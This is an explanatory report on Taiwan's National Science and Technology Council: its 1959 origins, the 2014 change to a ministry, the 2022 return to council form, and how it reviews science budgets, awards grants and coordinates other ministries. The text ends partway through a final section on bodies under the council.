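# Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council: from the 1959 science council to the 2022 restructuring

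## How did Taiwan's science council begin, and why did it become a ministry in 2014?

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the part of Taiwan's cabinet that funds academic research, runs the science parks and coordinates science policy across ministries. Kooperation international's *Taiwan*, an entry in a German guide to research abroad, classes it as a ministry-level council. It was a council from 1959 to 2014, then the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) until it took its current form on 27 July 2022.

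### Ministries, councils and ministers without portfolio

Taiwan's cabinet and executive branch are both called the Executive Yuan. A premier heads it and directs its agencies. Most agencies directly under the premier are ministries (部) or councils (委員會).

Ministries and councils have equal standing in law but different purposes. Under the basic law on central agencies, *中央行政機關組織基準法* (2025), each ministry handles one of the main functions of government and closely related business. The Executive Yuan may set up a council where it needs to integrate policy. The law now caps ministries at 15 and councils at nine. Councils are meant to be smaller, with four to six operating divisions compared with a ministry's six to eight.

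*行政院組織改造後機關委員會統合功能之研究* (朱 and 曾, 2012), a study funded by the cabinet's own research commission, examines how councils were meant to differ from ministries. A ministry plans and carries out policy in its own field. Because new problems tend to cut across fields, the reformers wanted councils to study, plan and evaluate policy for the cabinet, as staff to the premier. The distinction isn't sharp, since ministries also have to coordinate with each other. After 14 interviews, mostly with serving and former officials, and five discussion groups with outside experts, 朱 and 曾 concluded that a single head ran each council, much as a minister would, and that few heads had the rank or reputation to bring other agencies into line. None of the interviewees came from the science council, so the finding applies to it only by analogy.

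A minister without portfolio (政務委員) is a cabinet member whose post does not include heading a ministry, but who often coordinates several. The Executive Yuan Organization Act (*行政院組織法*), promulgated by the Office of the President in 2010, provides for seven to nine such ministers and allows them to also chair councils.

### The council of 1959

The historian Yang Tsui-hua (楊翠華) reconstructed the council's founding from letters, diaries and minutes. *胡適對臺灣科學發展的推動* (楊, 2002) starts the story with a 1947 essay by Hu Shih, the philosopher who was then president of Peking University. Hu wanted the state to put its money into five to ten universities for ten years, until China could train its own scientists and give them somewhere to work. He called this academic independence. The government did not carry out the plan. It lost the mainland and moved to Taiwan, and Hu went to live in the United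 States.

The idea came back by way of a physicist, Wu Ta-You, who had taught in Taiwan as a visiting professor. In April 1957 Wu urged the government to adopt a long-term plan for science, with a first stage of five or ten years, and warned it against paying only for work with an obvious use. That November the members of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, chose Hu as their president. Hu asked Wu to turn the argument into a concrete plan, and in May 1958 took the result to Vice President Chen Cheng, who became premier soon afterwards. (Academia Sinica's *President Hu Shih Proposed to Draft Academic Development Plan* puts Hu's request to Wu in 1959, but Hu's letter asking for the plan dates from February 1958.)

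Under the plan, the president, the vice president, ministers and university heads were to sit on a top committee, and the budget was US$9 million over five years. On 22 August 1958 a meeting led by the vice premier approved the outline and set aside about US$2.1 million for the first year, roughly twice what Hu had asked for. The next day China began bombarding Kinmen, an island that Taiwan holds just off the Chinese coast, and the government shelved the plan. When the cabinet returned to it in November, it halved the funding and dropped the top committee, leaving the Ministry of Education and Academia Sinica to run the programme together.

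The presidential office approved the Guidelines for the Long-term Development of Science in January 1959. Academia Sinica's governing council and the education ministry founded the National Council on Science Development at a joint meeting on 1 February, where they adopted a charter that Hu and a few colleagues had written overnight. Hu chaired the new council as president of Academia Sinica, and the education minister, Mei Yi-chi, was vice-chair. The full membership met twice a year, an executive committee handled business in between, and three specialist committees covered mathematics and physical sciences, biology, and the humanities and social sciences.

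The council was meant chiefly to fix low academic pay. A university teacher earned less than 2,000 New Taiwan dollars (NT$) a month, and second jobs were common. Wang Shih-chieh, a member of the executive committee, wrote in his diary in 1960 that good scholars abroad would not come home for such wages, that those at home had no time for research, and that standards were falling. The council offered research grants of NT$1,600 a month for professors and NT$800 for junior staff, which roughly doubled their incomes. It awarded 267 of these grants in 1960 and 558 in 1963. About 30 research chairs a year paid more and allowed their holders to hire assistants, which was new in Taiwan.

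Salaries took less of the early money than equipment and buildings, which took around 80 per cent, most of it American. By the council's figures, US aid for 1959 to 1963 came to about NT$151 million, against NT$72.5 million from Taiwan's government. 楊 doubts that the council could have opened without the aid. The Americans reviewed every project on which the council spent aid money, a condition Wang disliked. The guidelines reserved at least 80 per cent of the fund for natural science, basic medicine and engineering. Legislators called that unfair to the humanities, and Hu and Mei had to ask them for two or three years' grace.

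Hu died in February 1962, and Wang took over a council that was running out of money. The United States planned to end its aid in 1964. The government's dedicated budget line stopped after 1963, leaving a share of state enterprises' profits, which varied from year to year. In August 1963 a team of American and Taiwanese inspectors reported that the laboratories now had a basic framework but too few researchers, and called the shortage the most serious problem at every site they visited. The cabinet did not agree to a regular budget, of NT$60 million a year, until October 1964. Wang put his hopes in five new research centres, funded mainly with leftover aid money, which were meant to train scientists in Taiwan and slow the loss of talent abroad.

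### The National Science Council

Wu, still overseas, thought the centres overreached. He believed the time for speeches about the importance of science had passed and Taiwan needed a plan that fitted the people and money it had. In March 1967 Wang resigned. 楊 could not fully establish why, but connects the resignation with rumours of Wu's return. Within weeks Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's president, brought Wu back to lead a new science committee inside the National Security Council, which gave him the chance to write such a plan. Academia Sinica's *Academician Wu Ta-You was Appointed as the Chairman* also records the appointment. China's first atomic bomb test, in October 1964, may have influenced the decision.

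Scholars and the education ministry had run the old council jointly. In the summer of 1967 the government reorganized it as the National Science Council (NSC) and placed it under the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. Academia Sinica's councillors lost their automatic seats, and control of science policy passed from them to Wu's committee.

The council was renamed the NSC in 1967, although a Taipei Times editorial on the opening of the NSTC in 2022 gives the year as 1969. *Progress in Science* (1967), a news report published that October in the government magazine Taiwan Review, covers the NSC's first plenary meeting, on 22 August 1967. Wu chaired the meeting. The council had 29 members and a fourth specialist committee, for engineering and applied science, and its budget was rising by a third to US$2.27 million. Academia Sinica's history, the magazine 科學發展 (2011) and Taiwan Review's *High-tech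 Future* (2019) also give 1967. *High-tech Future*, an anniversary article, includes the ministry's photograph of that first meeting.

The NSC's work spread well beyond grants to universities. The Hsinchu Science Park opened in 1980, and others followed. A national space programme began in 1991. In March 1997 the NSC adopted rules for what it called national science and technology programmes. These had to have long-term goals, involve several ministries and disciplines, and link basic research to its industrial use. *調查報告*, a report by the Control Yuan (監察院), Taiwan's government watchdog, describes these programmes. By October 2013 the NSC was also writing four-year science plans and reviewing, monitoring and evaluating government science programmes. *Role of National Science Council in Taiwan's Science and Technology Development*, a presentation by Chou, the head of the science division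 at Taiwan's office in Washington, lists these tasks alongside research funding and the science parks.

By then, the council was organized under an amendment that the Office of the President promulgated on 2 January 2008, *行政院國家科學委員會組織條例修正第十二條、第十四條及第十五條條文* (2008). A chair ran the council with two or three vice-chairs. The Executive Yuan picked another 8 to 14 members from four groups: ministers without portfolio, heads of the central agencies concerned, heads of research institutes, and scholars or other experts. These members served three-year terms without pay. The institute heads and scholars could hold foreign citizenship, which made sense because Taiwan's best-known scientists had often made their careers abroad.

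The agency's full name in that law is the Executive Yuan's National Science Council. It was already a cabinet body, and its chair held the same special-appointment rank as a minister. The 2014 change did not raise the agency's rank, though press reports at the time called it an upgrade to ministry status.

### Why a ministry

The change was part of a much larger government reorganization. The chronology in 林's (2014) master's thesis, *行政院組織法修正變革之政經分析，1987-2013*, begins in July 1987, when the premier ordered a revision of the Executive Yuan Organization Act two weeks after the end of martial law. The cabinet sent a bill to the legislature in 1988 and withdrew it in 1990. It sent further bills in 2002, 2004, 2005, 2008 and 2009, and legislators passed one on 12 January 2010. President Ma Ying-jeou had said a year earlier that the aim was a lean, flexible and effective government that would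 make the country more competitive.

The new act provided for 29 agencies: 14 ministries, eight councils, three independent commissions, two staff offices, the central bank and the National Palace Museum. Science was fourteenth on the list of ministries, and none of the eight councils dealt with it.

The reformers' test for telling ministries from councils helps explain the choice. Ministries were to carry out policy and councils to integrate it. The NSC looked like a ministry because it funded the work of thousands of laboratories and managed industrial land. But it also reviewed science programmes across the government, which was much closer to the reformers' idea of a council, so a later cabinet could reasonably apply the same test and reach the opposite conclusion.

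Officials at the time talked more about what the ministry would achieve than about administrative theory, and the reason they gave most plainly was industry. According to FundIt's *Ministry of Science and Technology (Taiwan) (MOST)*, an entry in a French directory of research funders, the new structure was meant to tie academic research more closely to industrial development. The NSC had been moving that way for some years, so the ministry gave more prominence to an existing policy. The NSC started a scheme in 2011 to help professors and students turn discoveries into companies, and the national science plan for 2013 to 2016 included linking research and industry among its goals, as a presentation on the Japan Science and Technology Agency's website shows.

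Ma emphasised different aims when he opened the ministry. Taiwan Today's *ROC launches Ministry of Science and Technology* (2014) reports that he expected it to coordinate state resources better and to work with other agencies on basic research and recruiting talent. Ma noted that Taiwan was spending 3.06 per cent of its economic output on research and development, less than South Korea, and said more of the money should go to basic research. The ministry seems to have fallen short on basic research, which the Taipei Times complained in 2022 had stayed below a tenth of research spending throughout the ministry's eight years.

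The cabinet approved the ministry's organization bill on 20 January 2011, and a legislative committee finished reviewing it that May. It then took until 22 January 2014 for the president to promulgate the act, 總統府's *科技部組織法* (2014). Article 2 gave the ministry eight duties:

1. planning national policy for science and technology;
2. planning, coordinating and evaluating the government's science and technology programmes, and reviewing the science budget;
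3. promoting basic and applied research;
4. promoting major research and development programmes and supporting academic research;
5. planning, promoting and managing policy on forward-looking industrial technology, and assessing the technology;
6. developing the science parks;
7. managing the Executive Yuan's National Science and Technology Development Fund;
8. other matters of scientific and technological development.

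Much of this restates the NSC's old work in statutory language. The fifth duty comes nearest to the promised link with industry, but it covers policy and assessment and doesn't mention universities or the companies that might use their results. The second duty left the ministry responsible for coordinating and judging programmes across the government, although it now had the form of an agency for a single field.

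The bigger change was in the agency's leadership. The act provides for a minister, two political deputies, one career deputy and three bureaus to run the science parks, but it has no article on council members. The ministers without portfolio, agency heads and scholars who had sat on the NSC under the 2008 rule no longer had seats by law. Other parts of the cabinet therefore lost their formal place in the science agency just as Ma was asking it to work more closely with them. Given what 朱 and 曾 found about councils in general, the practical loss may have been small.

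The premier chose Chang San-cheng, then a minister without portfolio, as the first minister, Taiwan Today's *Partial ROC Cabinet reshuffle announced* (2014) reported on 27 February. The ministry opened on 3 March 2014. Its own notice on rules for research with industry, 科技部's *行政院國家科學委員會辦理產學研究計畫補助案件之利益迴避暨保密原則部分規定修正草案對照表*, confirms that it took over the NSC's powers that day. Some reference pages wrongly give 3 February, and NTU Scholars' *National Science and Technology Council* (2024), a record in National Taiwan University's research database, gives February in its English text and March in its Chinese text.

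## Why was the ministry turned back into a council in 2022, and what did the law change?

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) coordinated and evaluated science programmes across the government, but it had the same rank as the ministries that ran them. The cabinet's main argument for making MOST a council again was that a ministry was badly placed to do this work.

### The case for a council

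After the bill passed, OpenGov Asia, a news site on technology in government, published the ministry's explanation. The ministry acknowledged "limitations" in how it communicated and coordinated with other agencies. It said a council would bring agency heads and scholars together, raise decisions on science policy to cabinet level, and help the cabinet divide science funds among the ministries. It compared the new body to the National Development Council (NDC), which does the cabinet's general planning. It said the old National Science Council (NSC) had focused on building up early-stage, "upstream" research, while the new council would follow research through to its use in industry.

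The Control Yuan found that no one had proposed a new national science and technology programme, a large project involving several ministries, since the NSC became MOST. The ministry answered that the cabinet had promoted cross-ministry projects in other ways, including a mobile broadband plan and an industrial plan called Productivity 4.0. But a new government stopped tracking Productivity 4.0 less than a year after the plan began and moved parts of it into its own plans. The Control Yuan pointed to both the reorganization and the change of government, so its finding is weak evidence that a ministry worked less well than a council.

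Wu Tsung-tsong, MOST's last minister and a former deputy head of the NSC, made a different argument in *Executive Yuan to Do Away with MOST*, a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS, from before the cabinet had settled on a plan. He said a ministry had more power to carry things out, but people would suspect it of being "both a player and a referee". MOST paid for research and developed science parks while also reviewing the science budget, so it had an interest in the outcome of its own reviews.

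Turning the ministry back into a council didn't remove that conflict, because the 2022 law left the council in charge of the grants and the parks as well as the reviews. To separate the two roles, the government would have had to give the grants and parks to one agency and the reviews to another.

Wu also played down the difference between a ministry and a council. In the broadcaster's English version, he said there "isn't too much of a difference in terms of mission". In Chinese, he said the choice of form should not matter much if the agency took on start-ups as one of its tasks. He added that the head would have the title "minister" in English either way.

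His first remark contains an argument against the change, since a council might be worse at carrying out policy. Becoming a council also would not raise the agency's rank, so it would still be dealing with equals. Requiring the chair to be a minister without portfolio, whose work often spans several ministries, partly met that objection, but it could not guarantee that the person chosen would have the standing to persuade the other ministries.

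### One package with the digital ministry

The reorganization began with plans for a digital ministry, which President Tsai Ing-wen announced in her inauguration speech on 20 May 2020. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' chronology, *History*, the cabinet chose its personnel administration in February 2021 to draft the digital ministry's law, and on 25 March the cabinet approved a package of bills to create the digital ministry and a defence agency for mobilizing reserves, and to turn MOST into the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC).

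Legislators passed the science bill on 28 December 2021. Taiwan News (2021), citing a MOST press release, reported that the council could start work as early as March 2022. Tsai promulgated the new Organization Act on 19 January, but the act let the cabinet set the starting date, and the council did not open in March.

The NSTC opened on 27 July 2022. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's science and tech minister vows to cultivate more female talent* (2022) described Wu that evening as the minister of the "newly restructured" council. MOST's powers under 11 statutes moved to the NSTC the same day, according to an official table of the laws affected, *配合行政院組織改造以111年7月27日作為新機關組織調整生效日者之變更管轄機關法律條文表*. The statutes range from science parks and space to cancer prevention and environmental education. A final entry in the table transfers any powers that MOST held under other laws.

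Some accounts date the council to August 2022, probably by confusion with the digital ministry, which opened on 27 August.

### Making room for a ninth council

In 2021, Article 31 of the basic law on central agencies allowed only eight councils for integrating policy, and the Executive Yuan Organization Act of 2010 already listed eight. Legislators therefore had to raise the limit before they could create the NSTC. The legislature's comparison of the old and new articles shows the limit rising from eight to nine, and the only reason listed is that MOST was becoming the NSTC.

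The amendment did not change the separate limit on the number of ministries. The Office of the President (總統府, 2022) published all the changes together in gazette no. 7584, which lists digital affairs in place of science as the fourteenth and last ministry. The cabinet could therefore create a digital ministry without increasing the number of ministries. This may have mattered as much as the arguments about coordination, and it helps explain why the two changes were made together.

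### The two acts compared

The 2022 law formally amends the 2014 act on MOST and gives it a new title. Both versions have ten articles in the same order, so the changes are easy to find.

| Article | 2014 act | 2022 act |
|---|---|---|
| 1: purpose | Promote science, technology research and their application | Plan, coordinate, review and allocate resources for them |
| 2(1): policy | Planning | Planning, coordination, review and resource allocation |
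| 2(2): programmes | Planning, coordination and evaluation of government programmes; review of the science budget | Planning, coordination, review, resource allocation, management and evaluation of national programmes |
| 2(5): industry | Planning, promotion and management of policy on forward-looking industrial technology; technology assessment | Planning, coordination and promotion of policy on that technology and on start-ups from universities and research institutes |
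| 3: head | A minister | A chair who is also a minister without portfolio |
| 3: deputies | Two political, one career | Two political, one career |
| 3: members | None | 11 to 15, whom the premier selects |
| 5: subordinate agencies | Three science park bureaus | The same three bureaus |
| 7: department heads on professors' terms | Five named departments | Any main operating department |
| 8: contract specialists | Up to 110 | Up to 110 |

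The other duties changed little. The council still promotes basic and applied research, supports academic work and major research programmes, develops the science parks and manages the national science fund. The rules on posting staff abroad also stayed the same.

The main change to the duties is the repeated addition of "resource allocation". The 2014 act had the ministry review the science budget. The new act drops the wording about budget review and has the council allocate resources for national policy and programmes. It does not define "resource allocation" or give the council the final decision on any other ministry's budget, though allocating money sounds like a larger power than reviewing how others propose to spend it.

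The 2014 list of duties left out start-ups that grow out of academic research, and the fifth duty now includes them. Wu had brought up the same task when he compared ministries with councils.

### The chair and the members

The clearest change is in Article 3 of the 2022 act, which requires a minister without portfolio to chair the NSTC as a second post. This is an exception to the basic law, under which an agency's head must serve full-time unless another rule says otherwise. The Executive Yuan Organization Act already allowed ministers without portfolio to chair councils, but had no matching provision for ministries.

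One person had already held both roles before the 2022 law. The financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in May 2020 that Wu, then the minister without portfolio for technology, would also head MOST. The law made a similar arrangement compulsory for his successors. One of them, Wu Cheng-wen, held both posts in January 2026, according to his biography for a conference that month.

Article 3 also restored the positions of council members, which the 2014 act had left out. The premier chooses 11 to 15 members from among the heads of research institutes and relevant central agencies, scholars, and other experts. Unlike the 2008 rules for the NSC, the new act doesn't list other ministers without portfolio among those eligible, and it has no provisions on members' terms, pay or citizenship.

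It doesn't specify what the members do, either. It doesn't provide for a schedule of meetings, a quorum or a vote, and the basic law puts an agency's head in charge of its business. The members' role therefore looks advisory, although a chair could choose to give their meetings more weight.

The NSTC resembles the NDC in its chair but not in its members. The NDC's act, in the English text from the National Development Council (2013), also requires the chair to be a minister without portfolio, with three deputies of the same grades as the NSTC's. It uses the same formula of planning, coordination, review and resource allocation. But the NDC has 17 to 27 members, all from the government. The act names the ministers of finance, economic affairs, transport, labour, agriculture, health, environment and culture, along with the central bank governor and the head of the budget office. The list also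 included the science minister.

By contrast, the NSTC's act names no ministry and sets no minimum number of agency heads, so a premier could give most of the seats to academics. That might improve the scientific advice, but fewer ministries would be represented when the council discussed their programmes. If the purpose was to get ministries to settle their differences, the NDC's membership suits it better.

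### Departments and staff

The NSTC's staffing table provides for 222 posts. This total excludes contract specialists and also the chair, because the holder is already a minister without portfolio. The posts include three deputy chairs, a chief secretary, four counsellors, ten department heads and 40 section chiefs. Another 35 are in the personnel, ethics and accounting departments, which have their own heads.

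The staffing table names five of the ten departments, all of which deal with research. The rules for a national science prize mention a sixth, for planning, and a list of regulations that the council renamed mentions a seventh, for industry and the science parks. The seven are:

- natural sciences and sustainable development
- engineering and technology
- life sciences
- humanities and social sciences
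- science education and international cooperation
- comprehensive planning
- industry–university cooperation and science parks

Even if the other three of the ten are all support units, which don't count towards the basic law's norms, the NSTC has seven operating departments. That is one more than the norm of four to six for a council, but within the norm of six to eight for a ministry. The NSTC has this many because it kept a ministry's workload. Exceeding the council norm doesn't break the law, because the range for councils is a guideline.

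The agency also remained larger than it was before 2014. The 2008 rules gave the NSC eight department heads and at most 20 section chiefs, half the present number.

The NDC's staffing table from November 2022 lists more than 440 posts, including 53 senior specialists, while the NSTC has ten specialists at that level. The NDC needs more people because it covers every field of policy, and the NSTC can call on its contract staff. Still, the NSTC has few senior civil servants to spare for studying other ministries' plans.

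### Was it a promotion?

The NSTC has the same legal rank as MOST did, since ministries and councils are equal in rank. The ministers without portfolio who now chair it hold the same grade of special appointment as MOST's ministers did. The Taipei Times (2022) described the council as both "ministry-level" and a top agency for guiding science, but only "ministry-level" describes its legal rank.

The NSTC's Organization Act lets it coordinate other ministries and review their programmes but gives it no general power to issue them orders, although MOST promised in its announcement an organization that "surpasses the position of ministries and committees". Under Article 14 of the basic law, an agency can direct another that isn't subordinate to it only where a law or regulation expressly allows it. If a ministry refuses to cooperate, the chair has to persuade it or take the matter to the premier.

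The restructuring mostly added to the council's functions. According to *Taiwan NSTC*, a profile on the site of the research-funding network M-ERA.NET, the council kept MOST's four missions: promoting science and technology, supporting academic research, developing science parks and fostering start-ups. It also took in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had not been part of the ministry, and so gained more staff for the coordinating work that the new act emphasizes.

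Little changed for researchers applying for grants. The council's list of amended funding rules covers all 27 points of the main regulation on research grants, but the changes are to names and titles. "Ministry" became "council", "deputy minister" became "deputy chair", and the Chinese term for the departments changed from 司, which ministries use for their divisions, to 處, which councils use.

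## How does the council coordinate other ministries, and has it worked?

The NSTC can't give other ministries orders, so it influences them mainly through money. Each year it reviews the research programmes they want to run and proposes how much the government should spend on science.

### The cabinet's science staff

In 2022 the NSTC absorbed the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which did the staff work for the cabinet's Board of Science and Technology. The board brought ministers and outside experts together under the premier. According to Kooperation international, the NSTC absorbed the board itself. Neither body managed university grants or science parks, so the merger moved the office's staff into an agency that competes with other ministries for money.

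Writing about councils in general in 2012, 朱 and 曾 concluded that the cabinet and its ministers without portfolio should coordinate ministries in Taiwan, rather than a specialised agency, and that these ministers needed their own analysts. They had looked at the United States, Britain and Japan, where ministries generally settled everyday matters among themselves and took their disagreements to the cabinet. The NSTC partly follows this recommendation, since its chair is a minister without portfolio who now has analysts but also runs an agency.

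### The yearly budget review

A four-year science plan sets the broad priorities. The plan for 2025 to 2028 developed from a conference in December 2024 that nearly 1,500 people attended, 37 per cent of them from industry.

Ministries then write programme proposals. Before ministries submit these, the NSTC meets their deputy heads and holds separate meetings on particular themes or projects. 朱 and 曾 had recommended this kind of early consultation, before ministries finished drafting major plans and budgets.

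Specialists in each field review the proposals. The NSTC briefs these reviewers and convenes them in groups to resolve disagreements. It also links the records of each programme's review, progress and results, so reviewers can see how a ministry's earlier work turned out.

Next, the NSTC's members meet to fit the ministries' plans together and agree on a total. The Organization Act doesn't mention this step, so the members have a larger role than its wording suggests. The cabinet then adopts the government's general budget, and the legislature has the final vote.

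The budget for 2027 followed this timetable. On 15 July 2026, the members agreed to a record science budget of NT$176.8 billion, according to *116年度科技預算1768億元創高 強化AI新十大建設* (2026), a report by 中央社, Taiwan's national news agency. The priorities were ten AI projects and five industries that the government calls "trusted", including semiconductors and military equipment. The total was about 6 per cent higher than for 2026, an increase of NT$10.3 billion according to 台灣大紀元's *科技預算創高 明年增至1768億元* (2026).

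The science budget was a record, but it grew far more slowly than government spending as a whole. By law the 2027 general budget had to reach the legislature by the end of August, an official said in 中央社's *政院8月拍板116年總預算 納人口新戰略、國防規模受矚* (2026), and the cabinet adopted it on 20 August. It set spending at more than NT$3.9 trillion, NT$891.6 billion above the 2026 level, according to 謝 (2026) in *116年度總預算案拍板！歲出歲入都是3.9兆餘億 雙雙創新高*. That is a rise of nearly 30 per cent, partly because of a cash handout to the public and higher defence spending.

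The 2024 budget shows how the money divides among agencies. That year 27 of them ran 443 programmes.

| 2024 science budget, NT$ billion | Basic research | Priority policies | Routine science work | Special infrastructure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSTC | 36.4 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 62.1 |
| Ministry of Economic Affairs | 0 | 29.3 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 43.4 |
| Academia Sinica | 12.0 | 0.8 | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
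| Ministry of Digital Affairs | 0 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| 23 other agencies | 0 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 22.8 |
| All | 48.5 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 21.1 | 151.7 |

Only the NSTC and Academia Sinica received basic research funding. The NSTC competes more directly with the economics ministry for priority policy funding, of which the ministry had about half and the NSTC about a quarter.

### Checking the results

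Programmes are also graded while they are running. Academia Sinica (中研院) published its 2024 grades under the government's monitoring manual. Its programmes on new treatments and on quantum research facilities were graded "excellent" (優等), and one on large-scale energy storage received a lower grade (甲等). The reviewers liked the storage programme's battery performance but found its data analysis thin and wanted a closer comparison with the best foreign technology.

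They also suggested that the quantum programme take on chip design and manufacture. According to the academy's grades for 2025, the programme would continue in 2026 with that work included, so the reviews can change what a programme does. However, the published comments on programmes graded "excellent" are almost entirely about what should happen next, with little about how good the research was.

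When a multi-year programme ends, the ministry responsible writes a final evaluation. A flow chart from 2023, *行政院所屬各機關中長程個案計畫總結評估報告作業流程*, sets out the deadlines. The ministry lists its finished programmes by the end of January, and the NSTC tells it by the end of March which ones it will re-examine. The reports are due at the end of June. Reports on cabinet-approved programmes go to the cabinet, which passes them to the NSTC. The NSTC re-examines its selection and sends its conclusions to the cabinet for agreement.

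Agencies keep the reports on programmes they approved themselves and send the NSTC only a list. The NSTC therefore re-examines some government research programmes, chosen largely by its own staff, and leaves review of the rest to the ministries that ran them.

### How the council awards its own grants

The NSTC uses a separate procedure for the grants it gives to researchers. The rules, *國家科學及技術委員會研究計畫審查機制及審查委員遴選作業要點* (2022), provide for two stages.

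In the first stage, at least two specialists normally review each proposal in writing, and a large or important project may have more. Members of a panel for the discipline recommend the reviewers, usually from a list generated from the NSTC's database of researchers. They can recommend someone outside the database if they explain why. In the second stage, the panel discusses the written reviews and recommends a decision.

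The heads of the NSTC's academic departments propose panel members after consulting scholars in the field, and the chair of the NSTC approves them. The selection must take into account expertise and the balance between specialties, regions, public and private institutions, and the sexes. Panel members serve for up to three years and must then wait at least a year before returning to the same post, which makes it harder for a small group to control a discipline's funding.

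Reviewers must also withdraw from cases involving relatives or colleagues in the same department, under the council's rules on recusal and confidentiality. They may not use a review to gain a benefit, such as a role as the project's co-leader.

Rejected applicants can appeal under *國家科學及技術委員會補助專題研究計畫評審申覆作業要點* (2022), but they need specific proof that a reviewer clearly misjudged the content and that the mistake affected the whole assessment. Applicants who won a grant can't appeal, even if they wanted more money. Outside experts examine each appeal, then a committee of the NSTC's deputy chairs and academic department heads decides. Because the same department heads propose the panels, the appeal is only partly independent of the original decision.

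The system is older than the NSTC. MOST's 2016 rules already had the two stages and the minimum of two reviewers. They also required that the written reviews be anonymous and that the panel agree on the reviewers, but the 2022 text has neither requirement.

### Player and referee

These safeguards only partly address the concern of MOST's last minister that one agency would be both player and referee. Peer review helps the NSTC choose fairly between professors' projects, but it doesn't help decide how to divide the science budget between professors and the economics ministry's industrial research.

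The NSTC has a large stake in that second question because it receives more of the science budget than any other agency, 41 per cent in 2024. According to 台灣大紀元's *AI算力、太空布局加碼 國科會預算近900億元* (2026), it proposed NT$89.73 billion for itself for 2027, about NT$13.6 billion more than for 2026. The whole science budget was to grow by only NT$10.3 billion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same spending, so the other ministries did not necessarily lose money, but results like this make them doubt the council's impartiality.

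The 2024 figures, however, suggest that the NSTC did not favour itself over its main rival, the economics ministry. The NSTC's science budget grew by 18.4 per cent that year, while the ministry's grew by 21.1 per cent.

The NSTC is subject to some outside checks. Specialists from outside the government take part in the budget review, the heads of other agencies can sit as NSTC members, and both the cabinet and the legislature can change the result. These checks are weakest when the NSTC evaluates its own finished programmes. According to the 2023 flow chart, the NSTC's Science and Technology Office helps with the staff work when these programmes are re-examined. The office is separate from the departments that run them but works under the same chair. The cabinet still has to agree to the result, but it bases its decision on papers prepared by the NSTC.

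### Key technologies and AI

The NSTC also coordinates the protection of Taiwan's "national core key technologies". Under the rules for identifying them (*國家核心關鍵技術認定辦法*), the NSTC's chair heads a committee that decides which technologies go on the list, so that the trade secrets involved can be protected under the National Security Act.

A technology qualifies if its loss to a foreign country, to China or to another hostile force would seriously damage Taiwan's security, competitiveness or economy. It must also meet one of two further conditions:

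- Taiwan needs to control it because of international agreements, national defence or the protection of critical infrastructure.
- It could give Taiwan a leading technology or make an important industry much more competitive.

The NSTC appoints the committee's 21 to 27 members from public research institutes, universities, industry, the security and justice services, and agencies that fund research. The committee meets at least once a year and decides by majority vote, with a quorum of half its members. The Organization Act contains no such rules for the NSTC's own members, so other agencies have a firmer role in decisions on this subject.

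An office in the NSTC follows new technology and suggests candidates for the list. Every agency that funds research must also regularly search its own field for candidates and have experts review them. The cabinet announces the final list and names the agency responsible for each technology. The NSTC can therefore give another ministry a new duty through its suggestions, but the cabinet issues the order.

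Legislators passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025, making the NSTC the national authority responsible for it. But the premier convenes a committee on AI strategy, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs develops a framework for classifying risks. As with the science budget, the NSTC has to coordinate ministries that keep their own powers.

### Results since 2022

The clearest change since 2022 is in the size of the science budget, which was NT$151.7 billion in 2024, 14 per cent more than the year before, and is planned to reach NT$176.8 billion in 2027. Cooperation is easier when budgets are growing. 朱 and 曾 cite a 1997 study by the American scholar Lambright of a US programme on global environmental change, in which agencies had more reason to work together if it brought them larger budgets. Coordinating ministries through a large cut in the science budget would be harder, and the NSTC has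 not yet had to do so.

There is some evidence of joint work. Of the 443 programmes in 2024, 54 belonged to more than one agency. In one of these, the interior ministry, the economics ministry and the NSTC worked on drones and self-driving vehicles, and developed a navigation kit that combines Taiwanese chips with an American flight control system. This is more joint work than the Control Yuan found when it looked for new national programmes under MOST. But the comparison isn't exact, because a programme shared by only two agencies can count as joint.

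In an August 2022 editorial, the Taipei Times wrote that competition for resources among the science agency, the economics ministry and the National Development Council had caused tension for years. It argued that the NSTC should take over functions from other agencies and supervise the plans they started.

A case from MOST's last years shows the friction that could arise between ministries. The Control Yuan examined a building for a joint research centre that was due to take tenants in the third quarter of 2020 but did not open until April 2021. MOST wanted five floors for testing self-driving vehicles, cyber security and other smart technology, and a sixth for start-ups, which was very different from the original plan by the economics ministry's small-business office. The NSTC, which inherited the case, replied that it had kept parts of the original plan, including the rules for managing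 the building, and expected the building to be 86 per cent full by the end of August 2022. The Control Yuan accepted the explanation.

朱 and 曾 noted that ministers' limited time for meetings also hinders coordination. They counted five to eight political appointees in a typical ministry abroad, at least ten in an American department, and at most three in a Taiwanese ministry. The NSTC has three, the chair and two political deputies. The 2022 law expanded the council's coordinating duties but did not increase the number of officials senior enough to carry them out.

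Basic research made up a lower share of all research and development in Taiwan under MOST than in other major economies, where the Taipei Times put it at 10 per cent or more. In 2024, basic research made up 32 per cent of the government's own research budget, but that figure leaves out companies, which do most of Taiwan's research and development and little basic research. The national share can therefore stay low even while the NSTC's grants grow, because the NSTC can protect government funding for basic research but has little control over total research spending.

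The effect of the extra money on the quality of research is less clear. In *振興科技提升研發效益* (2026), a presentation to university presidents that January, NSTC chair Wu Cheng-wen said that research funding had risen throughout the past ten years but results had improved only a little. He partly blamed the habit of counting papers, patents and licensing income, which had helped Taiwan while it was catching up with richer countries. He wanted to judge research by its originality and its value to society and industry. In medicine, for example, that would mean asking how widely doctors used an approved drug or device and how well it worked.

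Legislators objected to how the NSTC grades the national centre for disaster reduction, which had received the top grade every year from 2020 to 2024. According to 總統府's *國家災害防救科技中心及國家太空中心115年度預算案審查報告（修正本）* (2026), the evaluators gave each indicator a general score and averaged the scores, with no numerical standard for what a score meant. Some work that had beaten its target did not receive the corresponding marks. The legislators wanted more detailed, quantified scoring and gave the NSTC three months to report back.

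## How does the council oversee the National Applied Research Laboratories and other bodies?

Seven bodies work under the NSTC but outside its departments, including the disaster reduction centre, whose top grades legislators questioned. The seven have three different legal forms, and a body's form largely determines how much control the NSTC has over it.

| Legal form | Bodies | How the NSTC controls them |
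|---|---|---|
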